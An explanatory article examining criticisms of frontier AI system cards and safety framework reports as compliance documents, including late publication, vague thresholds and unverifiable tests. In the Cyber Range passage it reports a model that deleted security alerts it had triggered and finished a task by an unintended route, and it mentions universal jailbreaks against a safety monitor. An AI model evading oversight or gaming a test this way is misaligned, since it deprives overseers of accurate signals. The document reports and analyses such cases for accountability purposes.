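# Criticisms of frontier AI system cards and safety framework reports as compliance documents

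## What system cards and safety framework reports are

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes how it tested a new model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. The developer writes the report itself and normally aims to publish it alongside the model. OpenAI and Anthropic call these reports system cards, and Google DeepMind calls them model cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, uses "model report" for all of them. The reports have become routine. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists sixteen cards dated 2026 for the Gemini family of models alone.

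The card relies on a safety framework, which is the developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other company policies cover lesser harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

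A framework report applies the policy to one model and states whether that model reached a threshold. It can be a separate publication or a chapter of the system card. OpenAI staff compile an internal Capabilities Report on each major model and, if the model is dangerous enough to need special protections, an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI publishes a summary in the system card and reserves the right to redact or condense what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety.

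Business customers and software developers read these documents to learn what a model does well and where it fails, while governments, safety researchers and journalists look for evidence about severe harm. McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps outsiders avoid both too much and too little caution, and gives them time to prepare for dangerous abilities before they arrive.

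### The parts of a card

GPT-5.3-Codex is an OpenAI model that writes and runs software with little supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, has most of the parts found in other system cards.

It opens with disallowed-content tests, which measure how often the model produces material that OpenAI's policies forbid. The test conversations resemble difficult examples from real use, and OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary traffic. The new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-5.2-Thinking. OpenAI says it does not think these tests reflect the real-world risk of a model built for coding, and that it includes them partly "for consistency with our general practice".

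The system card then covers risks specific to the product. For instance, a coding agent asked to "clean the folder" can delete a user's files by mistake. OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The agent also works by default in a sealed-off environment without network access.

The capability results take up much more space. For biology, OpenAI asked the model to find out why laboratory experiments had failed. All the models compared scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%) on one set of 108 questions, but above the median expert (22.1%) on a set of 350 virology questions. For AI research, one test used 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The cybersecurity results, which matter most for this model, are discussed below.

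OpenAI bases the framework classification on these results. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology and chemistry, as it had other recent models. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. It ruled out "High" for AI self-improvement.

The last large part concerns safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also monitors conversations in two stages: a fast filter picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model judges how dangerous it is. Users who misuse the model can lose access, and those who often use the riskier functions must verify their identity. OpenAI reports that the people it paid to attack these defences spent 3,526 hours on the monitor. They found six complete "universal jailbreaks", meaning techniques that got forbidden output on all six of the sample requests, and 132 cases that the monitor should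 have blocked but did not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed further strengthening but that the flaws should not delay the release, since the monitor was one of several layers of defence. The part ends with a list of remaining risks.

Two outside firms also contributed. Irregular, a security company, ran its own hacking challenges, and Apollo Research tested for deception and sabotage. OpenAI summarizes their results in the card.

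### From a test score to a release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. One example in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card is the Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated computer networks. In each one, the model gets a goal, such as stealing a credential and using it to reach a second machine, and has to work out the attack itself.

The test helps assess whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a "Critical" one opens a route without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". No single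 test measures that directly, so OpenAI looked at past incidents that had caused severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills (finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from end to end, and doing so consistently), and chose one test for each skill. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

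A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out its full ability. In the Cyber Range, for example, OpenAI gives the model 16 tries at each scenario and counts a single success as a pass. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on any one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass about 81% of the time with 16 tries, and 10% of the time with one. The first figure is relevant to a patient attacker who can try 16 times, and the second to an attacker who must avoid detection and may get only one chance. OpenAI scored a different test, CVE-Bench, on single attempts because of this second kind of attacker.

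Refusals also complicate testing, because a model that declines to answer looks like one that cannot. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. Irregular allowed the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up. Testers may still miss a technique that someone discovers a month later, so the *Preparedness Framework* treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

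GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios (80%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight. In one of the three scenarios it failed, the model at first found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and completed the task by a route that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI closed the gap, and the model then failed. On CVE-Bench, which consists of real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. On the third test, a set of professional hacking puzzles, the two models were level.

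With these scores, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to pass all three indicative thresholds. OpenAI calls strong results on the three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, since the simulated networks lack the defenders and clutter of a real one. There was also evidence against a High rating, as the model solved nothing on one of Irregular's test suites, which requires planning an attack over several stages. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule this out, so it would treat the model as High.

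The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers, reviews the test results and either decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. If a model is rated High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group judges whether they do and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The group found the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sufficient, and OpenAI released the model. Critics later disputed whether OpenAI had followed its framework when using the model internally.

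At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place even during development. Astra became OpenAI's first model at that level in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company had concluded that a suitably equipped Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

### Origins

These documents grew out of a much shorter one, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine learning model come with a record of one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned about unequal performance, because commercial face analysis systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and nobody had found out until the systems were in use. The card would have nine sections, including the model's intended uses,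 the test data, and results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type. The two worked examples were for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. Mitchell and colleagues hoped the cards would reach readers well beyond engineers, including policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. They also wrote that the card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques.

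That template was designed for models with one job. A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of intended uses, and its worst failures may have little to do with unequal error rates. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) points out that the original model card has a section for ethical considerations but none dedicated to safety evaluations or risk assessments.

In March 2023 OpenAI attached the GPT-4 System Card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The card described GPT-4's dangers, including that it could give illicit advice and produce convincing falsehoods, and what OpenAI had done about them. The word "system" fits because the card covers usage policies and monitoring as well as the model. OpenAI conceded in the summary that its measures "are limited and remain brittle in some cases".

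Publishing these reports became a commitment in July 2023, when the US government obtained voluntary pledges from seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to publish a report for every significant new public release. Each report should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment covers only models more powerful overall than any released at the time, and companies need to disclose results on dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure is responsible.

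Safety frameworks became a shared commitment ten months later, when sixteen organisations, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. Signatories promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. A closing definition adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

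Some of these duties became law in 2025 and 2026, notably through California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice. OpenAI now maintains a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these legal duties.

### Four criticisms

As the documents multiplied, critics came to make four complaints about them.

- Developers sometimes publish the document only after the public can already use the model.
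- The documents leave out details of the tests that an outsider would need in order to check the results.
- The thresholds are so vague that no test result could clearly cross them.
- Developers reuse text from one model's document to the next, so that much of it conveys nothing about the model in question.

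## What makes a safety document a compliance document

A compliance document is one that the developer wrote mainly to show that it had met a duty, regardless of how much readers can learn from it about the risk. Reports published out of duty can still be informative, as investors learn a good deal from the accounts that listed companies must publish. The criticism of system cards therefore has to be more specific than that a duty prompted them.

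Compliance documents are easy to confuse with false, incomplete or standardised reports. A false report states something untrue, such as a score the model never got, whereas a compliance document can be accurate in every sentence. An incomplete report leaves something out, sometimes for good reason. For example, a system card might omit the working prompts from a bioweapons test because they would help people who want to build such weapons. A standardised report uses the same headings and measures as other reports, which can make it more useful by letting readers compare models.

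Critics also use the word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing". Scholl proposed it in *Safetywashing* (2022) for people who misleadingly present themselves or their projects as better for AI safety than they are. Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train AI to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Researchers have since applied the word to measurement. Ren, Basart and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety, and the more recent *Safety Washing* uses the term for evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe a model is.

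Safetywashing is an accusation about a company's image, whereas a compliance document can serve its purpose without impressing anyone, because the company only needs to be able to point to it. Safetywashing is also hard to prove. A commenter on the forum post *Beware safety washing* objected that anyone can look at a firm's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety.

### Auditors, aircraft and employers

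The suspicion that official reports drift away from their subject is older than AI. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, set out a general version of it in a lecture to chartered accountants, *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004). Power begins with auditors, whose job is to deal with the "primary risk" that a company's accounts are materially wrong. Over time, they also came to worry about the "secondary risk" that they themselves would lose money or reputation. Each firm has good reason to protect itself, but Power was concerned about the total effect as professions, insurers and governments that handle risks for others put more and more of their effort into avoiding blame.

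Power argued that when rules demand visible compliance, organisations build trails of documents, and their staff start to fear being seen to break the procedure more than they fear the original danger. Frank opinions go unrecorded, or appear only in coded language among disclaimers. Power's examples included university references, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to look into applicants instead. Power predicted that reports by auditors and others would "default to a standardized form with defensive, uninformative wording". Power doubted that liability law was the main cause of this, though many people blamed it, and expected a change in the law to have only a small effect on habits that had become part of how organisations work.

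The lecture has little evidence behind it. Power had leafed through 20 years of issues of two accountancy magazines, and he called his observations "impressionistic". The rest is reasoning and examples, so the lecture is best read as proposing a plausible mechanism that still needed testing.

The Nimrod case offers much stronger evidence, though mostly about a single aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Since 2002, British regulations had required every military aircraft to have a "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe for a given use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The Nimrod's safety case had taken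 nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The inquiry's executive summary, available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each party failed to address the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer. The Ministry of Defence team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

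BAE's concealment made the Nimrod safety case partly misleading as well as empty, but Haddon-Cave thought the emptiness was common in military safety cases. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists twelve faults. Consultants wrote safety cases "for compliance reasons only", in a repetitive format, and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. They argued that the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Auditors then checked the process and ignored the substance. A former railway inspector had already told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that audits "tended to chase paper trails". Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be shorter and renamed "Risk Cases", with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

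There is disagreement about how far the Nimrod lesson extends. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, found a critical paper on safety cases a little unbalanced at times because it covered this one well-known failure significantly more than it covered other commentators and researchers. But there is little proof that safety cases work, and Habli, in *Safety Cases*, was still asking which research methods could provide it. Ironically, the oil, nuclear and rail industries developed safety cases after accident inquiries had shown that compliance with standards was not enough, according to the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*.

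Power and Haddon-Cave say less about why an outside authority would keep accepting such documents. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, studied that question in American courts. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but never clearly defined it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant (Talking About Organizations, *Organizations and Law*). They wrote policies, set up grievance procedures and ran diversity training. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that these measures were often largely symbolic, and that courts came to treat them as signs of fairness without asking whether they had any effect. She called such a measure a "symbolic structure", which she defined as "a policy or procedure that is infused with value irrespective of its effectiveness" (quoted in *Laurie Edelman scholarship and mentorship in action*, 2023).

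Of the three bodies of work, Edelman's has the best data. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred that employers had not discriminated from the mere presence of such procedures. Judges did this most when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. The second condition also applies to new AI models, because outsiders can rarely see their capacity for harm.

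In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of *Working Law*, Dobbin notes that the book also draws on a survey of employers, interviews with managers and years of professional journals. In Dobbin's summary, the symbolic measures are sustained by "evidence that they work in court" rather than by evidence that they work. Dobbin grants that they sometimes help, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) examines the conditions under which they might.

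### The argument and its weak points

By this reasoning, AI developers will tend to put only as much in their safety documents as they need to pass. People check whether a developer has met a duty to publish by looking for a document, and writing more than the duty requires takes effort and gives outsiders material to use against the developer.

Whether a check goes beyond confirming that a document exists depends on who is checking. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) reports that in early studies, government reviews of employers' affirmative action raised both the number and the rank of Black employees. Dobbin recalls that in the 1970s the US government set standards for its contractors and enforced them, until the Reagan administration gutted the system. An inspector with authority can examine what an organization does as well as its paperwork.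 The first commitments to publish system cards, however, were voluntary. The 2023 White House text listed the topics a report should cover, and anyone can confirm that a report covers them without judging the content.

The claim about effort and exposure is only half right, because writing more takes little extra effort. By the time a developer writes its card, it has already run the tests, and OpenAI's staff have already compiled an internal report on them. Exposure is a more serious worry, but saying too little is also risky. In one of Power's examples, Shell planned in 1995 to dispose of the Brent Spar, an old oil installation, at sea because it had calculated that this would do the least environmental harm. It failed to explain this to the public, and it lost money when people boycotted its petrol stations.

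A fear of exposure does not always produce short documents, either. Haddon-Cave found safety cases too long and repetitive, often because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor". "The least that will pass" therefore has to mean the least information, and a 200-page card could fit that description. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), a close reading of eight release documents from four developers, warns that a comprehensive report can give readers confidence before they understand its limits.

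The drift toward compliance follows only if nothing rewards a developer for saying more, and reputation might. Power concedes that for a firm whose assets are mostly reputational, protecting the public and protecting itself can be the same thing. Customers may prefer a supplier that admits faults. Researchers at other laboratories also read the cards, and a developer that wants their respect has a reason to explain how it reached its conclusions. Samadi found documents that let an outsider trace the reasoning from a measured ability to a threshold, then to safeguards and a release decision.

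A published form can also invite scrutiny. In the comments under Scholl's post, one reader recommended "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire for researchers who say their paper reduces the risk of human extinction. Another compared it to the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline to get faculty approval. A third replied that without a form there would be no written claim to attack.

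But candour benefits a developer only if readers can tell it from polish, and the first developer to try it bears the risk alone. Power thought it irrational for any single organisation to go first. On balance, the argument suggests that safety documents tend to become compliance documents, especially where nobody reads them closely, but that an expert audience or a determined inspector can limit this. Judging how far it has happened in AI requires examining the system cards themselves.

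### Four questions to put to a card

Whether a safety document is a compliance document depends on what the developer mainly wanted from it, but outsiders can see only the text and its date. Each of these questions is about something a document needs if it is meant to inform people, but doesn't need if it only has to exist.

- Did it come in time to matter? A safety case is supposed to catch hazards before the accident. A late report satisfies anyone who is checking that a report exists, but not a customer who has already had to decide whether to use the model.
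- Can an outsider check it? QinetiQ's signature was worthless because nobody there had read the reports. Readers need to know enough about how the developer ran a test to judge whether the conclusion follows from it.
- Could its conclusion have been different? Haddon-Cave called many safety cases "self-fulfilling" because they set out to prove the aircraft safe. For a test to mean anything, some result must have been able to change the decision. Audits can meet this standard. When a US law passed after the Enron scandal required auditors to give opinions on companies' internal controls, the regulator reportedly expected a fifth of the opinions to include reservations.
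- Is it about this model? After the same scandal, Dobbin writes, companies hired consultants to draft their ethics codes and got one-size-fits-all guidelines. Text that would suit any model tells the reader nothing about the one in front of them.

A system card can do badly on one question and well on the rest. For example, a developer may be right to withhold the details of a bioweapons test, even though this makes the result harder to check. It can still publish the card on time and state what score would have stopped the release.

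Both of the following paragraphs are invented, as are the developer and its model, Corvid 2. The first is plainly good.

> *This example is invented.* We are publishing this report on 7 April, a week before Corvid 2 becomes available. In March we trained a copy of the release version not to refuse, then gave it 60 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each. It solved 31 at least once. Corvid 1 solved 12. In January we decided that a score of 36 would delay the release until we had stronger safeguards. Four of the 29 failures came from faults in our own test files, so the true score could be as high as 35. An outside firm repaired those four tasks, ran the whole set again and got 33. We are going ahead, but the margin is small and we do not expect the next model to stay under the limit.

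The second is plainly empty.

> *This example is invented.* Safety is central to everything we build. Before release, we evaluated Corvid 2 rigorously across a broad range of risk areas, including cybersecurity, in line with our safety framework and industry best practice. The model shows improved capabilities while remaining within acceptable limits. Based on a holistic assessment, we are confident that appropriate safeguards are in place. We will continue to monitor the model and refine our approach.

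Every sentence in the second paragraph could be true, but the paragraph gives no date and no number that anyone could try to reproduce. It doesn't define "acceptable limits", so a score of 5 or 55 would fit equally well. The same paragraph could also be used in the report on Corvid 3 if the name were changed.

Someone checking only that the report had a section on cybersecurity would pass both paragraphs. But a journalist could take from the first a headline about a model three tasks short of its limit, and a lawyer could use its admission that the test files were faulty. The second contains nothing either could use. The four questions would not catch made-up figures, since a developer willing to invent them could write the first paragraph without running any tests.

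## Publication after the model is released

A safety document is late if people can use the model before they can read how the developer tested it. The obvious measure of the delay is the number of days between first public access and publication of the test results.

Both the model's release date and the document's publication date are open to argument. Developers often release a model in stages, beginning with an "experimental" version and a "preview". "General availability" comes later, when businesses can buy the finished product and rely on it, and updates follow under almost the same name. Developers may also publish the document in stages, with a short card first and the full results weeks later. The same document can be on time or three months late, depending on which two dates a critic or developer picks.

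### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's head of technology, called it "our most intelligent AI model" and gave its scores in mathematics, science and coding, but no safety results. Google labelled this first version "Experimental" and offered it to developers and Gemini Advanced subscribers. Within days, Google opened the model to all Gemini users (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in March*).

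On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the report a week later, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). In the meantime, Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, had explained the delay to TechCrunch. According to TIME's summary, she said that the model was experimental, that Google wanted feedback from a limited release, and that it would publish a card when the production version came out.

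The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after launch. It was short (Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight) and had only a brief section on safety tests. The next day, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, calling it "meager". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. According to the document, the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. A longer report followed in late June, and Google DeepMind dates the card's latest version to 27 June.

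The lag from 25 March is therefore 22, 34 or 94 days, depending on which document counts as the report. It also depends on the starting date. In its chronology *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, a campaign group that opposes the rapid development of AI, lists the "preview" version under 16 April, the same day as the card, and describes it as essentially the same model as the experimental one. From that date, the lag would be zero for the short card and 12 days for the evaluations.

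The fairest figure for the delay is 34 days. The public could use the model from March, regardless of the label Google gave it, and the first document with informative detail about the safety tests came out on 28 April.

The dispute returned in the summer. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now carries 63 names, including that of Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

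- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for releasing the safety reports on all future models;
- state for each model which government agencies and outside groups tested it, and when.

They got one date slightly wrong, writing that the card had appeared "a month later". Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken promises too, and that the group chose Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

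### What Google had promised

Google called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", which is defensible on a literal reading. The 2023 White House text sets no deadline for the reports it covers, and the Seoul commitments set none for such reports either. On that reading, a company that publishes three months late has still kept its commitment to publish.

Google's late publication conflicts with the purpose of the promises. The White House text begins with a duty to establish that a product is safe before the public gets it, and publishing the test results is part of that duty. Those results are also supposed to include adversarial tests of the model's "fitness for deployment". Readers who get them a month after deployment can still learn from them, but they can no longer object to the release or put off using the model.

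The "experimental" label is a weaker defence than the lack of a deadline. The White House commitment applies to public releases and makes no exception for unfinished ones. This release was not limited in any ordinary sense, since Google had given the model to hundreds of millions of free users and wrote at the time that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". The risk of misuse depends on what the model can do and who can reach it, but the label described how finished the product was.

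Under Google's rule, a model doesn't need a card as long as it remains experimental, however many people use it. Google's index of model cards has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, "was released as an experimental model only".

The White House commitments apply only to models beyond the "current industry frontier". Google had just announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and Nolan and Kahn judged that the commitments almost certainly covered it.

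The clearest breach concerned outside testers. At Seoul, Google promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help assess its models. Under that wording, a company can answer that no outsiders were involved, but it must still give an answer. Google's card of 16 April did not mention external testing. The update of 28 April mentioned third-party testers without naming them, and Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the British and American government institutes.

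Google did not answer until August, five months after the March launch, when it told TIME, which was preparing an article on the letter, that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model. It said it had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the launch, so the institute's work could not have influenced the decision to launch. That may not be a breach in itself, because the Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

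Some journalists thought the silence mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out in April 2025. Google claimed to have a better model, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it carried the same risk. There is no sign that this particular delay did harm, because the evaluations of 28 April were fairly reassuring, but users could not have known beforehand that they would be.

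### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had also published late earlier that year. In February 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing", but it published the system card 22 days later, by TIME's count. The delay was as long as the one before Google's short card but drew much less protest.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it did not plan to publish one. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored higher on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level that would have stopped a release. Kahn and Nolan noted that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

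The White House text is ambiguous about whether OpenAI had to publish a report. It defines the frontier by "any currently released models" and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "currently" means July 2023, almost every major model since then is in scope, including GPT-4.1. If it means the day of the new release, a company can release a model slightly weaker than the best one available without publishing a report. The second reading fits the word "frontier" better, but it exempts models that millions of people will use.

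The publication date of Grok 4's model card is less certain. xAI released the model in July 2025, and TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for it. However, the model card is dated 20 August 2025. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after that date. Going by the printed date, xAI published the card about six weeks after releasing the model, a longer delay than any plausible estimate for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluations.

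### Releases since late 2025

A three-week delay was unusual even in 2025. OpenAI published its report on o3 and o4-mini within a day of releasing the models, in the same week that Google issued its short card. TIME treated the Deep Research delay as an exception to OpenAI's recent practice. The table shows the delay for some later releases, with GPT-5 for comparison.

| Model | Public release | First safety report | Lag |
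|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Model card, by 18 November | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | System card, 5 February | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Model card, by 19 February | None for the card; no full framework report |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Less than a month |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | July 2026 | At most 22 days |

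The dates in these rows are not equally reliable. The card dates for the two Gemini models come from Google's index, which gives the latest update, so the first versions came out on or before those dates. The months for the last two cards come from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns system cards into trading cards. It does not give days, and its months may refer to the model's launch instead of the card's. Those two rows show that a card exists, but they do not rule out a delay as long as the one for Deep Research.

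GPT-5.6 Sol also has two possible release dates. OpenAI announced a preview on 26 June and limited it to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that the model's capabilities could be assessed first. The public launch came 13 days later, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. Unlike Google's experimental release, the preview was limited, so it makes sense to measure any publication delay from the public launch.

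Delays like the one that caused the 2025 dispute seem to have become uncommon among the largest developers. California's SB 53, which ties publication to deployment, gives them another reason to publish on time. There is less evidence about other companies. Free Systems lists nine cards from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic and one from xAI, for Grok 4.6. It lists none for Grok 4.5, which came out in July 2026, but the site covers only 28 cards, so the omission is weak evidence that xAI didn't publish one.

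Google's index also makes publication dates hard to check later, because Google replaces the date each time it revises a card. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows neither 16 April nor 28 April 2025. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon shows 13 October 2026, which does not establish when the card was first published. A developer that published on time could show it by listing the model's launch date and the date of each version of the card.

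Google DeepMind published a full safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, but only a summary in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is unclear whether that summary counts as a report. The company also gave inconsistent answers about whether 3.1 Pro was a new model in a survey included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard that grades nine AI companies on safety. In one answer, it said that its last "new" flagship model, for the purposes of its safety framework, was Gemini 3 Pro. In another, it linked to the 3.1 Pro card as describing tests on "our last release of a new model".

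### Two defences of a late or missing report

In April 2025, Google defended itself partly by telling Fortune that it would publish a more detailed technical report with the final version of the model family, and a more complete safety report "once per model family". Waiting can improve a report, because outside testers often get very little time before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the figures. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks on GPT-5 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August 2025, six days before release. It had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which tests for biological risk, spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

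A system card published on launch day can include only the testing finished by then. If developers put punctuality ahead of thoroughness, they may stop testing early or leave out unfinished results.

A developer can publish what it has at launch and add the rest later, as Google did between 16 and 28 April. Google had said from the start that it tested the model before release. If so, it had some results on 25 March and could have published them. Bankston thought the delay suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests, but he also raised the possibility of a new policy of withholding results until all users had the model. Writing up tests and getting lawyers to approve the text might explain a delay of a few days or even weeks, but the developer chooses the launch date and can start writing before it.

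Completeness also matters more to some readers than to others. A researcher who studies testing methods loses little by waiting until June for a better account. A hospital deciding whether to let its staff use the model needs the main results in March, as does a government preparing for new kinds of cyberattack. For them, a short card published on time with those results is more useful than a long one three months later.

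The other defence is that some releases add no risk worth reporting. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1 is somewhat persuasive. If o3 is better at nearly everything and OpenAI has found it safe to release, the weaker GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be the model that helps someone make a weapon. The o3 report came out the same week as GPT-4.1, so readers could follow the argument.

It works less well for how a model behaves. A weak model can be easier to trick than a strong one, or more willing to give dangerous advice, and its benchmark scores will not show this. Bankston made a similar point about Google's "once per model family" policy. Developers adapt models for jobs such as coding or cybersecurity, and the adapted version can behave very differently from the original.

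Even a small update after safety testing can make the released model different from the one tested. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and had not mentioned them in the card. The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the card had no way to assess that.

A full system card for every update would be excessive, and much of it would repeat the last one. But a developer that says a release adds no risk must have had some reason for that conclusion. It could publish a page on launch day that names the earlier model, lists what changed and gives both models' scores on the most relevant tests. This would take little work, and it would let outsiders notice when a series of small updates had added up to a large one.

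### Models in use before release

All these lags are measured from public release, but a developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad" internal deployment, in which many teams use the model for normal work. OpenAI answered "After". Only one of the other four companies that returned the survey appears to have answered the question, and it chose "Before".

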